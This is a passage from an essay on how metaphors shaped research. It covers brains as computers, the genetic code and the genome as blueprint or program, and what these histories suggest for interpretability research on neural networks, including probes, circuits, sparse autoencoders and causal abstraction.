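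Barack and Jaegle defended the practice of breaking a system into parts and studying how they are related. Brette answered with the example of three gears, each touching the other two. Any two turn smoothly together, but all three are stuck, which nobody could discover by studying them in pairs. In another reply, Ilenna Jones and Konrad Kording recommended interventions as a way to establish causes. Brette answered with the example of an office that has ten parking spaces and twelve employees. Observation shows that people who arrive early get a space, and an experiment in which one person arrives earlier confirms it. But if everybody arrives earlier, two people still have nowhere to park.

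In *The Bayesian brain*, Rahnev distinguishes a brain that behaves as if it performed a calculation from one that literally performs it. Good performance can't establish that the brain literally performs the calculation, because other methods may give the same answers. In the same set of replies, George Reeke argues more broadly that the computer metaphor led researchers to look for codes and programs that brains don't contain.

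Richards and Lillicrap (2022), in *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless*, respond to this kind of criticism by separating two meanings of "computer". They say that in computer science the word means physical machinery that could in theory compute anything computable, and that the brain is literally a computer in that sense. They say it isn't one in the everyday sense, and that the comparison is then a poor one. Lillicrap also co-wrote *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (Santoro, Hill and colleagues, 2019), which found coding an insufficient guide to building systems that learn to pursue goals in a changing world. A brain can be a computer in the computer-science sense without containing codes of the kind Brette criticises.

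Richards and Lillicrap are probably right that people in this debate often talk past each other. But the broad definition of a computer doesn't imply separate stores, stages or a search through a list, so nobody could have derived Sternberg's experiment from it.

### A chip that engineers already understood

It is hard to tell whether a method explains a brain, because nobody knows the right explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) connect. A simulation based on this map ran three Atari games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which Jonas and Kording treated as three behaviours of an animal.

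Computer science students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The unit that adds is built from simpler adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would produce a description like this.

Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first picture of each of the three games. Disabling 1,565 of them made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call one of the 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor", much as people speak of a grandmother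 cell, because the transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game.

They also tried six ways of analysing the chip's wiring and activity:

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several apparent types, some with a recognisable job | The chip has only one physical type, and the groups don't explain how it computes |
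| Plot each transistor's activity against the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong tuning in a few transistors | The five shown as examples do not directly control brightness |
| Look for transistors that switch on together | Weak links between pairs but strong patterns overall, as in brains | What the patterns are for |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products |
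| Test whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | Some real influences, such as the registers' effect on the accumulator, which holds results | Other real influences, such as the accumulator's effect on the registers |
| Summarise all the activity with six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip carries out an instruction |

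Most of these findings are accurate, but even together they don't explain how the processor works. The study tested the methods as researchers routinely use them, not at their best. It simulated only the start of each game, with nobody playing. Jonas and Kording say that disabling transistors would have revealed more if they had controlled the chip's instructions, for example by making it repeat the same sum. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have searched for one.

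### What carries over to neural networks

Interpretability researchers cite the study because Jonas and Kording had the same complete access to the chip that researchers have to a network, and still did not get an explanation of how it worked. Most of the patterns they found in the microprocessor were real, unlike the false signals from the dead salmon, so a statistical correction would not have removed them. Jonas and Kording mainly recommended trying methods first on systems that people already understand. Interpretability researchers have followed this advice by using compiled transformers and artificial activations made from known features.

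The missing Donkey Kong transistor is a weaker argument against looking for meaningful parts in a network. Donkey Kong is a program stored outside the processor, so no part of the processor could represent it. A trained network's weights contain both what it has learned and the means of using it, so a neuron for dogs is at least possible, and some image classifiers do have neurons for curves.

Researchers who study networks can also run the kind of controlled experiment that Jonas and Kording wanted, as the tests with Mary and John showed. Brette's objection to neural codes is easier to answer in networks. Using a probe to read a fact from a network's activations is like estimating running speed from heart rate, but researchers can also trace or alter the signal to find out what the rest of the network does with it. For example, the interventions on the circle of weekdays showed that two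 models calculate with it, not just that they behave as if they did.

Brette's parking problem remains, since the effect of changing one part may not predict what happens when many parts change together. The problem he illustrates with gears is less serious within a single run of a transformer, because signals pass through the layers in one direction. It matters more for an AI agent, whose actions at one step change the input it receives at the next.

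The storehouse picture of memory leaves out how recall and later questions can change what is remembered, and this omission only partly matters for language models. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so using a stored fact can't alter it as recall seems to have altered the rats' memories. But the model reads everything said earlier in a conversation, so a question about cars that "smashed" into each other can still influence a later answer about broken glass.

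## What happened when genetics took the gene as code, program and blueprint?

Biologists began borrowing from telegraphy, engineering and computing at about the same time as psychologists. In *What Is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger suggested that chromosomes contain a "code-script" for an organism's whole development, and used Morse code to show how many messages a few signs can form. But he thought the term was too narrow, because chromosomes also help carry out what they specify, as if an architect's plan were also the builder.

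Geneticists later described the gene as a code that cells translate, a blueprint that depicts the finished body, and a program that directs its growth. The code metaphor turned out to be almost literally true, though not in its most elegant form. The blueprint and program metaphors never became as exact.

### The code that had to be right

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical base, A, C, G and T, and a protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in about twenty kinds. By the mid-1950s, many biologists thought that the order of the bases determined the order of the amino acids. Two bases can form only 16 combinations, too few to specify twenty amino acids. Three can form 64, far more than needed, so people looked for a reason why only 20 would be used.

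In *Comma-less Codes*, Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) proposed a genetic code, which they published formally the next year. Nothing in a chain of bases marks where one triplet ends and the next begins. In the same way, ATEATEATE reads as "ate" from the first letter, "tea" from the second and "eat" from the third. They suggested that only some triplets stand for amino acids, and that reading from the wrong place gives only triplets that stand for none.

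Any amino acid can follow itself, so a triplet with a meaning must be able to appear twice in a row. This rules out AAA, CCC, GGG and TTT, because a repeated triplet such as AAAAAA reads the same from every starting point. The other 60 triplets fall into groups of three rotations, such as ACG, CGA and GAC. If ACG has a meaning, CGA and GAC must be nonsense, because both occur inside ACGACG. Each of the 20 groups can therefore supply only one meaningful triplet, so a code can have at most 20. Crick and colleagues also constructed a set of 20 that works.

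The result is less impressive because they set out to explain what they called "the magic number, twenty", and others had already arrived at that number by different routes. *Discovery of Proteomic Code with mRNA Assisted Protein Folding* describes an earlier code by the physicist George Gamow, and *The Roots of Bioinformatics* describes another that Gamow and Martynas Ycas had reached by 1955.

| Code | How it reaches 20 | What was wrong with it |
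|---|---|---|
| Gamow's diamond code | Amino acids fit into gaps between four bases. Two of the bases are partners, which allows 2 kinds of pair, and the other two form 10 combinations: 2 × 10 = 20 | Neighbouring gaps share bases, so some amino acids could never be neighbours, but real proteins show few such limits |
| Gamow and Ycas's code | The order within a triplet doesn't matter, which leaves 4 triplets with one letter, 12 with two and 4 with three: 4 + 12 + 4 = 20 | Order matters |
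| Comma-free code | One triplet from each group of rotations: 60 / 3 = 20 | Triplets such as TTT do have a meaning |

Gamow didn't have good grounds for expecting exactly 20 amino acids. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* notes that his first list of 20 left out some of the right ones and included some wrong ones.

In May 1961, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added RNA, the working copy that cells make of DNA, to an extract of bacterial cells. RNA has U where DNA has T, and theirs contained only U. The extract produced a protein made only of phenylalanine, one of the 20 amino acids. A run of U's therefore coded for an amino acid, which no comma-free code allows. *A role for circular code properties in translation* gives this experiment as the main reason biologists dropped such codes.

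In the same year, Crick, Sydney Brenner and colleagues showed that adding one or two bases to a virus's gene usually wrecked it, while adding three often restored it. Cells evidently read the bases in threes from a fixed starting point. In a 1956 note that opened with Francis Bacon's remark that nature is subtler than argument, Crick and colleagues had mentioned that the bases might be read from one end, but they set the idea aside because there was no evidence either way.

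By 1966, biochemists had worked out what all 64 triplets mean. *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* reports that 61 triplets stand for amino acids, and that most amino acids have more than one. The other three mark the end of a protein. No neat rule produces the number of amino acids in the code, which is 20.

The historian Lily Kay argued in *Who Wrote the Book of Life?* (2000) that the genetic code isn't a code in the sense that linguists or cryptographers use, only a table of correlations. She traced the language of codes and information in biology to wartime and Cold War research. Her objection works well against talk of a "book of life", but the table lets people predict a protein's sequence from a gene's, which is more than most metaphors offer. The code metaphor also gave researchers a definite question, though it is less clear that they needed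 the metaphor to answer it, because Nirenberg and Matthaei were biochemists outside the circle of theorists around Gamow and Crick.

The wrong code also proved useful, because it inspired decades of mathematical work on codes in which a reader can detect a wrong starting point. *Equivalence classes of circular codes induced by permutation groups* describes this work.

### Who is in charge of an embryo?

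François Jacob and Jacques Monod worked out how bacteria switch on the genes for digesting lactose only when lactose is available. In 1961 they wrote that the genome contains both blueprints and a program for making proteins. Later work on gene circuits, such as Alon's, built on their discovery. "Program" fits that discovery well, since some genes do switch others on and off according to conditions, but it fits the growth of an animal less well.

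The biologist Frederik Nijhout argued in *Metaphors and the role of genes in development* (1990) that taking "control" and "program" literally gives a highly distorted picture. He thought genes mostly supply the materials development needs, and sometimes set off changes that depend on the circumstances. Alligators, for example, have no sex chromosomes. An alligator embryo needs its genes to develop as either sex, but the temperature of the egg determines which sex it becomes.

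Programs take input, so a defender of the program metaphor could count temperature as input. But if everything that affects an embryo counts as input, the metaphor no longer implies that the genes are in charge. Brette's complaint about brains and algorithms applies here too.

Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian and philosopher of science, used the term "genetic determinism" in one of the Tanner Lectures for the belief that the causes of all biological development lie in the genes. In her books, she traced this belief partly to the way geneticists spoke of "gene action" long before they knew what genes were made of. This language let them get on with studying inheritance, but it made the rest of the egg seem like passive material. She also pointed out that one could reverse the computer metaphor and treat the cell as the program and its DNA as data. The comparison with a computer doesn't show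 which version is right.

In fruit flies, for example, the mother places RNA from a gene called bicoid at one end of the egg, and that end becomes the head. Without this arrangement, the embryo can't develop normally from its own DNA. But geneticists found bicoid in the 1980s by searching for mutations, so the focus on genes didn't stop them from learning that the egg matters, though it may have delayed them.

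The blueprint metaphor is easier to reject. Nerlich (2018) reproduces a series of posts by the geneticist Simon Fisher headed "Your genome is not a blueprint". Each line on a blueprint corresponds to part of a building, so someone could draw the blueprint by measuring the building, but nobody could write out a genome by measuring a body. Richard Dawkins has long preferred to call the genome a recipe, since no word in a cake recipe corresponds to a particular crumb.

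### The promises of June 2000

The most ambitious public use of these metaphors came when Bill Clinton announced the first survey of the human genome. In the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England* (2000), he predicted that genome science would revolutionise the treatment "of most, if not all, human diseases". Francis Collins, who led the public project, spoke of reading "our own instruction book". Craig Venter, whose company had run a rival project, spoke of a blueprint and said there was at least the potential to reduce cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes".

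Cancer still kills about 600,000 Americans a year. The promises have held up better for diseases with one main genetic cause. A drug that blocks a single faulty protein transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia soon afterwards, and in 2023 regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease.

The metaphors probably made the promises sound more natural, since someone who has a machine's instructions should be able to repair it. But the speakers were also celebrating a large investment and asking for more money. In the same speech, Venter said people are "much, much more than the sum total of our genes", so he could use "blueprint" without taking it literally.

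Another common phrase was "parts list". Dunham (2000), in *The Gene Guessing Game*, wrote that the Human Genome Project would not really end until people knew how many genes were on the list. Salzberg (2018), in *Open questions*, recounts that the project began in 1990 with an estimate of 100,000. The two drafts published in 2001 reported 31,000 and 26,588 protein-coding genes. By 2018 the main catalogues listed between about 19,900 and 21,300, which is about as many as a millimetre-long roundworm has.

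The overestimate seems to have come from a rough calculation rather than from the blueprint metaphor. In the 1980s Walter Gilbert divided the genome's 3 billion bases by a guess of 30,000 bases per gene, which gives 100,000 genes. The metaphor may explain why the low number was such a surprise, because it suggests that a more complicated organism needs more genes, as a more complicated building needs a longer list of parts. But cells can make several proteins from one gene by joining its pieces in different ways, and Salzberg cites estimates that this happens with up to 95% of human genes.

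### Fifteen hundred studies of the wrong genes

It is reasonable to speak of "the gene for" cystic fibrosis, a gene that Collins and others found in 1989. Depression also runs in families, and twin studies attribute about 37% of the differences in people's liability to it to genes. Until the mid-2000s, researchers could not afford to examine the whole genome, so they picked candidate genes that seemed likely to matter. Their favourite was SLC6A4, which makes a protein that transports serotonin, the chemical many antidepressants act on. *Major Depressive Disorder*, a review, counts more than 1,500 studies of over 200 candidate genes.

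When some of the early findings failed to replicate, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues suggested that the genes mattered only in certain environments. In 2003 they reported that stressful events raised the risk of depression more in people with a short version of the gene SLC6A4. Other researchers cited the paper more than 8,000 times.

Border, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, tested the 18 most-studied candidate genes for depression on data from 621,214 people. They registered their plan in advance and tried several definitions of depression and several kinds of hardship. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes. One of them, DRD2, showed an effect in one large data set but not in the other. They found no sign that stress or trauma brought out an effect of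 any gene.

Defenders of the earlier work had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely. Border and colleagues therefore simulated data in which half the diagnoses and half the reports of trauma were assigned by coin toss. Even then, they would have detected effects large enough for small studies to find. In their actual data, childhood trauma multiplied the odds of depression by about 1.66, so the measurements were good enough to detect a real cause.

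Small samples and selective publication explain much of what went wrong. The median study of genes and environments between 2000 and 2009 had 345 participants. Among those studies, 96% of new findings were statistically significant, but only 27% of replication attempts were. The strongest link that researchers had found by searching the whole genome multiplied the odds by 1.044, which would raise a 10% risk to about 10.4%, and detecting it reliably takes around 34,000 people.

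Depression can still be heritable. University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019) quotes Matthew Keller, who worked on the study, as saying that very many variants influence depression and each has a tiny effect. The phrase "a gene for depression" was only partly responsible for the mistake, because researchers also couldn't afford to look at more than a few genes. But someone who expected a few genes with large effects had little reason to think that a sample of 345 people was too small.

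### Does every gene affect everything?

Height has a similar pattern. Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An expanded view of complex traits*, report that the 697 clearest genetic associations together explain only 16% of the variation in height. They estimate that 62% of the places where people commonly differ by one letter of DNA are associated with height. Most of those differences probably have no effect themselves and are associated with height only because people inherit them together with a nearby difference that does. The estimate still implies that more than 100,000 differences have an effect of their own. In 1999, geneticists had considered 15 or more genetic locations for autism a strikingly high number.

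Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model, in which a modest number of core genes affect a trait directly and peripheral genes affect it only by influencing core genes. Genes in a cell are so interconnected that nearly every active gene is a few steps from a core one. Suppose a trait has 100 core genes and 10,000 peripheral ones, and each core gene contributes 20 times as much to the differences between people as each peripheral gene. The core genes then contribute 100 × 20 = 2,000 units and the peripheral genes 10,000, so about 83% of the differences come from genes with no direct effect on the trait.

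*The Omnigenic Model* (2017), by Boyle and colleagues, responds to several objections from other geneticists. Nancy Cox and Barbara Franke thought that the older word "polygenic" already covered the idea. Boyle and colleagues replied that people use that word for anything from 20 genes upwards. Xin He wanted more evidence about distant connections between genes, and suggested that some genes might instead act by changing the state of the whole cell. Boyle and colleagues accepted both of his points.

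The hardest objection concerns what makes a gene core. Boyle and colleagues suggest that core genes are the smallest set such that anyone who knew their versions and activity would learn nothing more from the other genes. They also mention looser definitions, such as the genes with the strongest effects or those whose role people can understand. These definitions could produce different lists. One reviewer of *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* asked whether a gene that directly regulates a core gene is core or peripheral. Subirana-Granés, Hoffman and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks*, list several studies that support the model but note that researchers still have no clear way to measure what peripheral genes contribute.

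More recent work suggests that the connections have some order. *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects* (2026) argues that genes form modules, which confine many effects to particular pathways. Gladstone Institutes' *Genomic Maps Untangle the Complex Roots of Disease* describes a study that combined two sets of data. One came from cells in which a researcher had disabled every gene in turn, and the other from the blood of people who carry damaging mutations. One gene, SUPT5H, affects how much haemoglobin a cell contains in three seemingly unrelated ways. It increases haemoglobin production, slows cell division and slows the recycling of the cell's own parts.

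### Eighty per cent or eight?

Fewer than 2% of the bases in human DNA code for proteins. In September 2012, ENCODE, a large project to catalogue the rest, announced that 80% of the genome had a biochemical function. Journalists declared the end of "junk DNA".

ENCODE had counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it showed any of several kinds of activity in at least one type of cell, such as being copied into RNA or having a protein attach to it. Dan Graur and other critics replied in 2013 that activity isn't function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. By the critics' definition, DNA has a function if natural selection preserves it, so that harmful changes to it tend to die out. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that about 8% of the human genome meets this definition.

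The two sides mostly agreed about the measurements. Ewan Birney, who coordinated ENCODE's analysis, wrote on the day of the announcement that a stricter definition would give a figure of around 20%. Neither definition is simply correct. A stretch of DNA that helps to cause cancer in old age may matter to a doctor even if natural selection doesn't act on it, but cells also copy a good deal of DNA by accident. *CHESS*, a gene catalogue that Salzberg helped to compile, reports extensive "transcriptional noise" like this. Gould and Lewontin's warning about spandrels applies to DNA too. The mistake was announcing 80% in a way that led people to assume the stronger meaning of "function".

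### Comparing genes with the parts of a network

The comma-free code seemed convincing because it produced a number that everyone already wanted. A circuit diagram that reproduces what a network is known to do has the same weakness, as the thousands of diagrams for the XOR network showed. The comma-free code also predicted that a run of identical letters would mean nothing, and one experiment refuted it. Interpretability researchers can look for similar predictions that their explanations make but that nobody used to construct them.

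The search for a depression gene resembles the search for a neuron that stands for one concept. Border and colleagues found that the famous genes did no better than other genes, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues found that BERT's neurons did no better than random directions. In both fields, such a comparison had seemed unnecessary because researchers had a plausible story about one part.

Loose definitions of function also cause trouble in neural networks. Whether a connection looks essential depends on how researchers remove it, and Cammarata's figure of 90% depends on what counts as a single job. Readers need the definition of "interpretable" to understand a percentage of interpretable neurons, just as they needed ENCODE's definition of "functional" to understand its 80%.

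The omnigenic model is a weaker guide to networks than it may seem, because it is about differences between people. A gene can be essential for growth and contribute nothing to differences in height if everyone has the same version. Even if 100,000 variants affect height, bone growth may still be fairly simple. Interpretability researchers usually ask how one network works and can experiment on it directly, so they don't need 34,000 networks to detect a small effect. "Program" also suits a network's weights better than DNA. An embryo needs an egg that its own genes did not build, while the weights, an input and ordinary software to do the arithmetic are enough to produce a model's output.

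The code metaphor succeeded in genetics because cells contain machinery that reads bases in threes and recognises where to start and stop. Biologists therefore had a fixed set of 64 triplets to decode, and different laboratories could agree on what each one meant. But no part of a neural network is known to read activations one dictionary entry at a time. Researchers choose how many entries a sparse autoencoder has, and two training runs can produce different entries.

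## Would interpretability have gone the same way without these metaphors?

Interpretability researchers might have done much the same work if nobody had mentioned circuits or dictionaries. They could read every number in a network, people worried about AI were funding the research, and a successful method was easy to copy. Similarly, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei deciphered the first piece of the genetic code without belonging to the circle that had been theorising about codes.

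The available tools also influenced what researchers studied. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on what transformers know about grammar. BERT and its variants supplied 58% of the results, probably because BERT was available early, worked well and suited many kinds of question. Researchers also concentrated on subjects such as parts of speech, which existing software labels easily, and 69% of the papers looked only at English. These choices can be explained without metaphors. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) cites a study which found that tasks and methods influenced natural language processing research more than metrics did, though that study didn't consider metaphors.

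Some of the work also predates the framings that later made it popular. Barez and colleagues note that in the 1990s researchers extracted algorithms from small networks and described them as finite-state machines, not circuits. In 2018 Anant Subramanian and colleagues used a kind of sparse autoencoder to make word vectors easier to interpret, and in 2021 a team that included Bruno Olshausen applied dictionary learning to a transformer. Those two projects also borrowed from signal processing, so researchers may still have needed the idea of a dictionary to develop the method, but they didn't need the story that networks pack in more features than they have neurons.

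### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Most researchers who study circuits and dictionaries call their field mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four ways in which people use the term:

| Definition | What counts as mechanistic |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Finding the causal steps inside a network that lead from input to output |
| Broad technical | Any study of a network's insides |
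| Narrow cultural | Anything by the community that grew up around Olah's circuits work and AI safety |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models |

Suppose a linguist in 2019 trained a probe on BERT's activations and did no interventions. Her study would count as mechanistic under both broad definitions but neither narrow one. If a member of the safety community posted the same study on a forum today, it would also meet the narrow cultural definition. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas remarked in 2024 that the distinction seemed to depend mainly on the authors' social network.

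Chris Olah coined the term, and he and his colleagues first used it publicly in their 2020 articles on circuits. At the time, most machine learning researchers worked on images, and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which researchers had begun to distrust because some of them changed little when a network's weights were randomised. Olah has said that he wanted to set circuit analysis apart from saliency maps, and for image classifiers the two methods did differ.

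That changed in 2021, when Olah's group turned to language models. Researchers in natural language processing had been looking inside such models for years, studying individual neurons, attention heads and directions, often with interventions. They had held a popular workshop since 2018 and had their own track at the field's main conference since 2020. Some of them complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods.

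### Did the word divide the field?

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the split to researchers' backgrounds and where they published. Many newcomers had entered the field because they feared AI might cause a catastrophe. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and some argued against publishing at all, in case it helped make AI more capable. Many language researchers didn't know this community existed. The split would probably have happened under any name.

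The word may have helped to keep the groups apart, though. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their reading lists on language models in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who follows one will miss the earlier work. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) warn that their search of the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" similarly misses forum posts and relevant papers that don't use the phrase. The search returned 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024, compared with 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence" in 2024 alone. But forgetting older work is also normal in language research, and *From Insights to Actions* cites evidence that most references in the field are to papers from the previous five years.

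These counts cover a field's name, not its metaphors. Nobody seems to have counted how often interpretability papers use "circuit" or "dictionary" as more than a label. This would be hard, because searching for a word doesn't show whether it influenced an experiment.

By 2024 the label "mechanistic interpretability" was attracting people as well as separating them. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, had given millions of dollars in grants for such research, and students wanted to work on it. Language researchers increasingly used the term for work they were already doing. After Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, many similar papers followed. These researchers were clearly following money and one another, but the research programme they followed was built on the idea of a dictionary.

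During the years of separation, other groups studied similar models with different metaphors in mind, which allows something close to a controlled comparison. The comparison is far from perfect, because the groups also differed in training and aims, and they have mixed since then. Sharkey and colleagues include people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and groups that work on two of the alternatives described below, so recent agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2020.

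### Looking for grammar in BERT

Linguists already had detailed theories of how sentences work, and they looked for the same structures in neural networks. Before neural networks became standard, language software was usually a pipeline. One program labelled each word as a noun, verb and so on, another worked out the grammar, and later ones determined who did what to whom and which words referred to the same thing.

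Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested whether BERT does these jobs in the same order. They trained probes for eight tasks, then measured which of BERT's 24 layers each probe relied on most and how much its score improved as it was given more layers. On average, the information appeared in the traditional order, with parts of speech earliest and coreference (what "she" or "it" refers to) near the end.

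Individual sentences didn't always follow this order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. The label changed to an organisation, meaning the team, only after later layers had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked". A strict pipeline couldn't revise an earlier label like this. Tenney and colleagues called the study exploratory and warned that finding information with a probe doesn't show how the network uses it.

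A probe might also learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the network. Hewitt and Liang tested this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) by giving every word a random label, so that "dog" might always be number 17. Since the labels mean nothing, a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a probe made from a small neural network identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy, but it also got 92.8% of the random labels right. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and only 71.2% on the random labels.

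Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, and it could rank layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Part of the first layer's advantage in accuracy may have come from making individual words easier to identify. This is a problem for any study that compares layers by probe accuracy, including the one that found the pipeline.

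The control has its own problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.48% of the random labels right even though other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. A network's activations carry information about which word is present, so success on random labels doesn't always come from what the probe learned. Researchers still use the idea, though. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to check that a probe isn't merely detecting where in a model's written reasoning an activation came from.

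Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether models with better probe scores also perform better on grammar. They trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from 32 models, then checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". Across all the pairs, a model's probe scores did not significantly predict how often it did so. With only 32 models, the test could have missed a weak relationship, but it should have detected a strong one.

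The broad order, with grammar before meaning, has held up better than the probes. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compared pairs of sentences without using probes. Some pairs had the same grammar but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush", and others were paraphrases. In DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, the representations of sentences with the same grammar were similar at every depth, while those of paraphrases became similar only towards the middle. Meaning therefore became clear later than grammar, but the grammatical information remained, whereas a pipeline might lead one to expect it to disappear once the model had used it.

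Anthropic's researchers reached a compatible result with attribution graphs. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that responded to the same idea in several languages were most common in the middle layers. Neither the pipeline metaphor nor the circuit metaphor seems to have been necessary for this finding. But the two groups spent their time very differently. The linguists tested dozens of grammatical rules and seldom traced how a model applied one, and only 19% of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed used interventions. The circuit researchers traced a few behaviours in detail and did not study most of grammar.

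### Starting from an algorithm

In causal abstraction, researchers first write down the algorithm they think a network uses, then test whether some part of the network plays the role of each step.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we suspect that it adds the first two before adding the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, it should store 1 + 2 = 3 somewhere and output 6. Given 4, 5 and 9, it should store 4 + 5 = 9 in the same place and output 18. If we copy the activations at that place from the second run into the first, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If it instead adds the last two numbers first, the copied value is 14 and the output is 1 + 14 = 15. The swap distinguishes the two algorithms, which otherwise always give the same answer.

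In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues used this approach on Alpaca, a 7-billion-weight model. They asked it to say yes only if a price lay between two limits. One candidate algorithm checks the price against each limit separately. Another measures the price's distance from the middle of the range. The team had a program search for directions in the activations that, when swapped, behaved like the variables in each algorithm. The first algorithm fitted well, and the second much less well.

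Wang and colleagues used similar swaps to find the Mary and John circuit, but they started with the model's parts and worked towards an algorithm. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the swapping technique to two 2020 papers, one by Jesse Vig and colleagues, who adapted a method from statistics to study gender bias, and one by Geiger and colleagues. Circuit research now depends on a tool that other people developed with a picture other than the circuit in mind.

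Both approaches also have the same weakness. Méloux and colleagues used a search of this kind when they matched two rival algorithms to the same tiny network. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues let the program match algorithm and network in arbitrarily complicated ways, and it found a perfect match between an algorithm that solves the Mary and John task and a model with random weights. A stated algorithm makes a test stricter only if researchers limit how it can be matched to the network.

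Causal abstraction also can't reveal an algorithm that nobody has thought of, whereas a dictionary can turn up surprises, such as Bricken and colleagues' third base64 entry. In this case, the difference in framing seems to have affected what researchers could find.

### Watching for sudden changes

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) describes developmental interpretability as the study of how a network changes during training, often using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics. This field borrows the idea of a phase transition from physics. A network might reorganise itself at particular moments during steady training, much as steadily cooling water turns to ice at a particular temperature.

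One tool is the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the training data constrain the weights. If a network has two weights and its error is the sum of their squares, the settings with an error below 0.01 form a disc. Lowering the limit a hundredfold, to 0.0001, shrinks the disc's area by the same factor, so the coefficient is 1. If only one weight affects the error, the settings form a strip, whose area shrinks only tenfold, so the coefficient is ½. A lower coefficient therefore means that the network is effectively simpler than its number of weights suggests.

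In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked this coefficient while training a two-layer language model. The coefficient divided the training into stages in which the model learned common pairs of words, then learned longer phrases, and then formed the induction heads that continue a repeated sequence. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in 2022 that induction heads form during a short period early in training, and they too called this a phase change. The two findings agree, but they aren't independent, because Hoogland's team knew what Anthropic had found.

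Circuit research has also exposed a limit of the physics metaphor. Small networks that do arithmetic sometimes memorise their training examples and then, much later, suddenly start getting new ones right. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that one such network had learned and measured how much of it was present at each point in training. The algorithm had been developing steadily long before the score on new examples jumped, and the jump came as the network discarded what it had memorised.

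The developmental approach also led to an experiment that would have made little sense to someone who studied only finished networks. Angelica Chen, Naomi Saphra and colleagues (2024) found a short period in the training of BERT-style models when some attention heads began to follow grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. The models did better on grammar tests soon afterwards. Models failed to develop those abilities normally when the researchers discouraged this pattern throughout training, but ended up better than usual when they discouraged it only briefly at the start, a result that even an accurate diagram of the finished network couldn't have predicted.

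### Where the groups agreed and where they parted

The clearest agreement was about the need for controls. Researchers found that randomised networks or random labels could produce impressive results with saliency maps in 2018, with probes in 2018 and 2019, and with sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction in 2025. People with four different pictures of a network made a similar mistake and found a similar remedy, so the mistake and the remedy can't have depended much on any one picture. The separation between communities may still have delayed the later controls, because anyone who had followed the argument about probes had good reason to try random weights on the first sparse autoencoders for language models.

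The response to polysemantic neurons is better evidence that a framing made a difference. Both communities knew about these neurons by 2021, but they responded differently. Some language researchers concluded that it made little sense to explain a large model as the sum of its neurons. Researchers who thought of features as the network's true parts concluded that those parts must be hidden, and put enormous effort into recovering them with sparse autoencoders.

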